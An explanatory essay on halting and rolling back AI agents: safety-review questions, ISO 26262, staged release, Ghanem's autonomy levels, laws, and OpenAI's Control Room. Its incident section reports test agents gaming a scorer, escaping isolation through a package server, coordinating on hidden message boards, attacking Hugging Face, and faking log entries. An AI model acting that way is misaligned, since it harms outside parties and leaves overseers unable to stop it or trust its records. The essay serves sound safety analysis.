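In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are much less worried. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. But a capable system can cause a catastrophe only if it also has power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and they think people can limit the power they give it. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as restricting each program to the access it needs, adding circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold, and making its actions reversible.

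They also expect businesses to want control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for caution, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. The comparison covers only four companies, so it is weak evidence about AI in general, but it does show a regulator withdrawing permission from a system already in use.

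"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If this is right, persuasion tools are less likely to disable public debate in the way Kokotajlo's third example describes. But this is a forecast, and much of the paper's optimism about control depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. They favour decentralisation because an agent that ran almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale before the market punished its maker. They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a separate problem of misalignment, and leave military AI out of their analysis.

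A reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A slow start helps only if people use the time and the later stages aren't much faster. Gradual changes can also be impossible to repair. The wholesaler's managers see each clerk leave, but every departure saves money. Publishing a model's weights isn't gradual, since it takes one upload.

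In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient without extraordinary restrictions on AI. They acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Their case that people can repair the damage therefore depends partly on preparations governments have not yet made.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

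The July 2026 incident supports both sides. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later examined the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and that 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents had reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the same server.

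Investigators traced the attack to the agents' attempt to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 exercises, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the exercises that came up on the agents' message board, 93 percent were among those 198. The agents hoped to learn from Hugging Face's files how to fool the automatic scorer, but the check they were trying to defeat didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

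OpenAI's ban on direct internet access functioned but was ineffective. When it blocked an agent's attempt to connect on 9 July, the agent went through the package server instead. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and the internet. On-call staff linked a 27 June monitoring alert to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the server out, so OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new board by a different method. Han and Boyle recommend requiring more evidence to restart a system than to stop one, but these tests restarted before the people in charge of the response understood what the agents had been doing.

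The attack was also fast, and it happened on a weekend. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a Hugging Face server, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

Hugging Face stopped the agents without OpenAI's help and without knowing whose they were. It closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and by 13 July it had cut the agents off. It found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with having "detected and stopped the activity". Hugging Face's response showed the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want, because it didn't depend on the developer keeping its own system under control.

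Nobody can tell whether Hugging Face's defence would have held against the whole group of agents, because the attack had weakened before Hugging Face cut it off. A large share of the agents' runs had ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and METR's investigators don't know why. Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Inside OpenAI's network, agents carried on until 19 July, when they gained full control of a research cluster and set off an alert. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

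OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do. In a later evaluation, it found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This suggests that ordinary controls work, but if such a reduction had left seven attackers instead of 700, one of them could still have found a way in and told the others.

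The independent investigation can't establish why containment failed, because the investigators and OpenAI agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards from its scope. The records were also not fully reliable, because in about 7 percent of the transcripts agents had faked some entries so that the log showed a different command from the one they ran. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. The investigators may have missed more skilful ones, particularly because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. An agent that can rewrite its own log makes later correction harder, even if it never touches the off switch, because it can hide what people need to repair.

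Some of the harm may be permanent, because the agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. But both companies kept the ability to correct later actions. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack, and it moved the weights into restricted storage. Even though it controlled the weights, it overlooked one version from the same family until 29 July. If the agents had copied the weights to machines elsewhere, the model would still have been running even after OpenAI shut down every version it owned.

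## How safety reviews use these concepts

Companies carry out safety reviews to catch oversights like OpenAI's forgotten model version before a system runs. The reviewers take the system's actions one at a time and ask six questions about each:

1. Who can undo it, and how long does that take?
2. When does it pass the point of no return?
3. How fast does a stop work, including the time to notice the problem and decide?
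4. What does stopping cost at the moment when someone is likely to need it?
5. Who may refuse the action, and can the system go ahead without them?
6. What test shows that the other answers are true?

An answer to the first question should be specific, such as "The database administrator can restore last night's copy in forty minutes, and did so on 3 November", which also answers the sixth. "We have backups" is not enough. Reviewers should also compare the answers. If stopping the agent takes ten minutes but its action becomes irreversible after one, they can't count the stop as a safeguard. If the agent runs overnight and only the administrator can undo its actions, someone has to be able to reach the administrator at night.

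### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers had a formal way of asking some of these questions long before AI agents. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers consider each malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it in three ways:

- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
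- **Exposure** runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time.
- **Controllability** runs from C1, if at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, if fewer than 90 percent could.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level of rigour for the engineering work. Adding the ratings gives the same result: a total of 10 corresponds to level D, the strictest, 9 to C, 8 to B and 7 to A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

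Suppose a fault could lock a car's steering at speed. People could die (3), cars spend much of their time at speed (4), and hardly any driver could avoid a crash (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. Suppose another fault could switch off both headlights on an unlit road. People could again die (3), but cars spend less time on such roads at night (3), and most drivers could brake safely (2). The total is 8, which gives level B.

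Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It leaves out how likely the fault is, because the level determines how hard the engineers must work to make the fault unlikely.

Controllability depends on whether a person can notice the fault, decide what to do and act before a crash. In a car without a driver, nobody can brake when the headlights fail. Unless other equipment can brake instead, the controllability rating goes from 2 to 3, and the same fault calls for level C. Taking a person out of a system can increase the risk from an existing fault, so a company that removes the human check from an agent's work should repeat its review.

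ISO 26262 has no separate rating for reversibility. One would add little for injuries, since severity already reflects how lasting they are. Software does need a separate rating, because faults that look the same at first can differ in whether their effects can be undone. For example, a shop's customers may see the same thing whether a fault hides their orders or erases them, but fixing the fault restores only the hidden orders.

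### Staged release and rollback

Software companies often limit the harm from mistakes by releasing a new version in stages. They might direct 1 percent of customers to it, watch for errors, and then raise the share to 10, 50 and 100 percent. Engineers call the first stage a canary release. If something goes wrong, they roll back by returning everyone to the previous version.

Each stage of a gradual release has to be large enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders an hour, and a new version corrupts one order in 200. If the new version receives 1 percent of orders, it handles 100 in an hour and has only a 39 percent chance of corrupting at least one. At 10 percent, it handles 1,000 in an hour, and the chance is over 99 percent. It would corrupt about five orders in that hour, compared with fifty if the shop had released it to everyone.

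Rolling back works only while the old version can still read the data. If the new version converts every address to a new format and deletes the originals, the old version can't read the addresses. Careful teams store both formats for a while and delete the old one in a later release, so they can still roll back until that deletion.

A rollback that nobody has rehearsed can make things worse. According to a 2013 account by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. When the firm began using the software on 1 August 2012, that server ran obsolete code and sent out many unintended orders. Staff guessed the new software was at fault and removed it from the other seven servers, which then ran the obsolete code too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

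Knight had installed the software in stages over several days but began using it everywhere on the same morning, so the staged installation revealed no problems in advance. A rehearsal on a copy of the system, with one server left out of date, could have shown that returning to the old version was no longer safe.

### A rule for how much an agent may do alone

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns similar questions into a rule for software security work, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it to find flaws. He rates each action on five criteria:

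- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether people can undo the action, and how quickly.
- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the acting model can check the result.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence what the model sees, or whether the action affects the models and checks themselves.

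Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". The ratings determine the highest level of automation allowed:

| Highest level | What the system may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | Act, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Undo is automatic and fast, consequence is low, an independent check is strong, and adversarial exposure is low |
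| L3, bounded autonomy | Act within limits set in advance, while a person can halt it and later audits a sample | The decision can't wait for review, and either undo or the check is strong; or the action meets all the L4 conditions but one |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepare the action and carry it out once a person approves | Consequence is high or undo is poor, and there is time for an informed review |
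| L1, advisory | Propose an action that a person then decides on and performs | The check is weak, and either consequence or adversarial exposure is high |

At a further level, L0, people do the work and the system at most supplies information, but the rule never requires this level. People always make some decisions, including whether to change the system's limits, switch off a safeguard or replace one of the models.

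The rule permits a lot of automation. An agent may sort security alerts at L4, and may block a suspicious internet address at L3 if the block expires by itself. It may also disconnect a live server at L3, but only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise a person must approve. Ghanem bases this partly on a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found.

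An independent check has to make different mistakes from the model it checks. Two models trained on similar data may overlook the same flaws, even if they come from different companies. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = share of outputs with a flaw that the check misses / (share of outputs with a flaw × share of separately planted flaws that the check misses)

Suppose 20 percent of a model's programs contain a flaw, and the checking model misses 10 percent of flaws that researchers planted. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, 2 percent of programs would get through with a flaw. If 6 percent do, ρ (the actual rate divided by the expected rate) is 3, and the checking model misses this model's flaws three times as often as it misses planted ones. A value near 1 means the check works about as well on this model's flaws as on planted ones.

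Ghanem's rule has two inconsistencies. He defines time-criticality as the time available divided by the time a review takes, so the most urgent actions score lowest, but the rule treats them as scoring high. He also writes that actions at L3 must be reversible, but his conditions for L3 accept a strong check instead. The conditions are probably the better guide, since they allow for something like an airbag, which engineers can test thoroughly but nobody can undo. Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each organisation. He presents his main claims as hypotheses, so nobody yet knows whether companies that follow the rule have fewer accidents.

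### A worked review

Suppose an online bicycle shop wants an agent to draft replies to customers, issue refunds, move its orders to a new database and publish posts on social media. The shop already sends its refunds to the card processor in one batch at five o'clock. A review might produce these answers:

| | Draft replies | Issue refunds | Migrate the database | Publish posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
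| **Who can undo it, and how fast?** | Any employee, in seconds, by deleting the draft | The finance clerk, in a minute, until the batch leaves; then only with the customer's help | The database administrator, in 40 minutes, by switching back | Nobody, once people have read the post |
| **Point of no return** | An employee sends the reply | The batch leaves at 5 p.m. | Deletion of the old database | Publication |
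| **How fast does a stop work?** | At once, since nothing leaves without an employee | The clerk can hold the batch in under a minute | Copying halts within a minute | Too slowly, since publishing takes a second |
| **Stop cost** | Staff write the replies | Customers wait another day | Two hours of copying, plus lost orders if the shop is open | The post goes out late |
| **Who may refuse?** | The employee who sends it | The finance clerk | The database administrator | The marketing manager |
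| **Test** | Try to send a reply from the agent's account | Request a refund over the limit, and cancel one under it | Restore the backup to a spare server and practise switching back | Try to publish from the agent's account |
| **Decision** | The agent drafts freely, and an employee sends | The agent refunds up to £50 for returned goods, within £1,000 a day; the clerk approves the rest | The agent copies at night, the administrator approves the switch, and the agent can't delete the old database | The agent drafts, and the manager publishes |
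| **Reason** | A bad draft does no harm until someone sends it | Small errors are affordable, and the clerk has time to catch them | Switching back works only while the old database exists | Deleting a post doesn't make people forget it |

Replies and posts are both L1 under Ghanem's rule. No program can reliably check whether a reply is right, and customers can write messages designed to mislead the agent. A post with the wrong price could be expensive, and no program can reliably check its wording either. In both cases the agent prepares the text and a person decides whether to use it.

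Refunds can be automatic because they go out in a batch at five o'clock, and the clerk can cancel any of them before then. If each refund left immediately, nobody could easily undo it, and the rule would require the clerk to approve even a £5 refund. The £50 limit keeps the consequence low, and software can check each refund against the warehouse's record of returned goods. The refund then fails only one L4 condition, adversarial exposure, because a customer might send back a box without the goods in it, so it belongs at L3. If every automatic refund in a day were wrong and nobody noticed, the shop would lose at most £1,000.

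If a customer reports that a bicycle arrived damaged but hasn't returned it, the warehouse has nothing to check, so the clerk decides the case. Ghanem's rule requires the clerk to form a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the clerk should see the customer's photographs and the order first. The clerk also has fewer requests to approve, which makes approval fatigue less likely.

The reviewers should treat the migration as three actions. The agent may copy the orders alone, because copying changes nothing that customers use and a program can compare the two databases afterwards. Switching the shop to the new database meets every condition for L4 except that its consequence is high. Read literally, the rule therefore allows L3, but it also calls for L2 because the consequence is high and there is time for a review. The shop should choose L2, the stricter level, since asking the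 administrator delays the switch by only a few minutes.

Deleting the old database is the irreversible step. The rule would let the agent delete it with approval, but keeping it for another month takes only some storage and gives the shop's staff time to discover missing orders. The agent therefore doesn't need a credential for deletion. But orders that arrive after the switch exist only in the new database, so the rehearsal has to include copying them back to the old one.

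The reviewers then have to consider the four jobs together. An agent that can read the order database and publish posts could publish customers' addresses, even if each permission looked reasonable by itself. The shop can reduce this risk by giving each job its own credential and keeping customer records out of sessions where the agent writes posts.

### What laws require

The law would require the shop to do very little of this. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires a way to interrupt an AI system and bring it to a safe state, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A shop's refund agent probably isn't one. The duty also falls mainly on the system's supplier, which must build in a way to stop the system and explain it in the instructions. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use that stop. A company using a high-risk system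 must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Even these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

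Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Some of these requirements have little to do with halting an agent. The Californian law, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

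Only the EU's act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system that is already running. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but the law doesn't establish which agency should act, and Perez doubts that the power would work. Vietnam's law is the clearest about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers have to fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

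None of the forty specifies the order in which to shut down the parts of a system. Rollback gets even less attention. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, recommends a rollback plan but doesn't require one. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard requires developers to describe their rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every copy of the system. This requirement is close to the first question in a review.

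In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Perez, it would require the largest AI developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, block a particular kind of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen reports that this means a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

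The bill would also require developers to preserve the model and its records when they stop it, so that investigators could find out what went wrong. It would give a public authority power over a running system, which no American law on AI does now. But a federal order would come far too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, and the bill targets catastrophes, so a company like PocketOS would still depend on its own review.

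### What developers have committed to

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mostly concern whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model from release. OpenAI commits to halting development of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

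That commitment can be weaker than it appears. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Perez, OpenAI isolated the model and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls, but continued development.

In October, Perez concluded that none of these frameworks requires developers to design interruptibility into their systems. Under Microsoft's 2022 standard, which comes closest, developers should make clear when and how people can interrupt a system, but the standard assumes that a way to interrupt it already exists.

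*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code of conduct that Microsoft released for its own models in September. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that follows the code will cooperate when someone stops it, but the code doesn't provide a way to stop a model that won't cooperate.

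OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes the central system OpenAI built to halt research jobs within 35 seconds. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software running the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests output. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room, and the software refuses the job's next request. The halt can take that long because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

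If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, so an agent can't keep itself running by disabling Control Room. The disadvantage is that one fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. A research laboratory can accept that more easily than a hospital could. Control Room doesn't cover the services OpenAI sells to the public, but the company says it has other ways to withdraw a model from those.

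Perez's finding therefore no longer describes what OpenAI can do, but it is still a fair criticism of what developers have promised. OpenAI has described a working system but has given outsiders no way to make the company keep it or prove that it works.

OpenAI has also moved towards formal reviews. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It described full safety cases as something to work towards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and the nuclear and aviation industries already use them. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public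 release. The model is therefore released in stages, with the last review before the stage at which a mistake would be hardest for OpenAI to undo.

### Where reviews fail

A review can ask the right questions and still accept a wrong answer, most often about backups. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the live customer database while trying to repair a copy of it. GitLab had several kinds of backup, but the daily one had been failing because the backup program didn't match the database version. The emails warning of the failures never arrived because the mail system rejected them. GitLab recovered most of the data only because the same engineer had happened to make a copy six hours earlier for another purpose. According to the company's own account, the underlying reason was that nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

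A reviewer who asked for a restored copy instead of a list of backup methods would have found the problem that day. The test also has to cover the kind of loss the backup is for. Railway's offsite copies let PocketOS recover from the deletion of a whole volume but didn't help the customer who had erased data inside a database.

Reviewers also make mistakes by trusting labels, including the advisory ones that suppliers put on their own tools. A reviewer can check a label by running the tool on a test account, having a colleague change something nearby, and then undoing the tool's action. If the colleague's change disappears, the action isn't safely reversible.

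An accurate label can become wrong when a supplier changes the tool it describes. Railway added a delay to its API deletions, and another supplier could remove a delay that its customers rely on. Companies should therefore repeat the relevant tests after each change. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ again after every change of model, because a check that worked well on the old model may miss the same errors as the new one.

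The answers about stopping are the hardest to verify on paper. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a supposedly closed training environment. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that didn't lead to the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for changing its procedures. The 2.5 hours it took to stop the agent is more than 250 times Control Room's 35 seconds, but if most of the delay came from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved very little time.

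Ghanem suggests logging how long each halt drill takes, because a drill can measure the whole delay. He also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the system with how often it is known to be wrong. If the bicycle shop's agent gets one refund in fifty wrong and the clerk has approved the last thousand, about twenty wrong refunds have gone through.

The shop could run its own drill by adding a false refund to the afternoon batch without telling the clerk and timing how long someone takes to cancel it. It should do this once while the clerk is on holiday, because the review named only the clerk as able to hold the batch.
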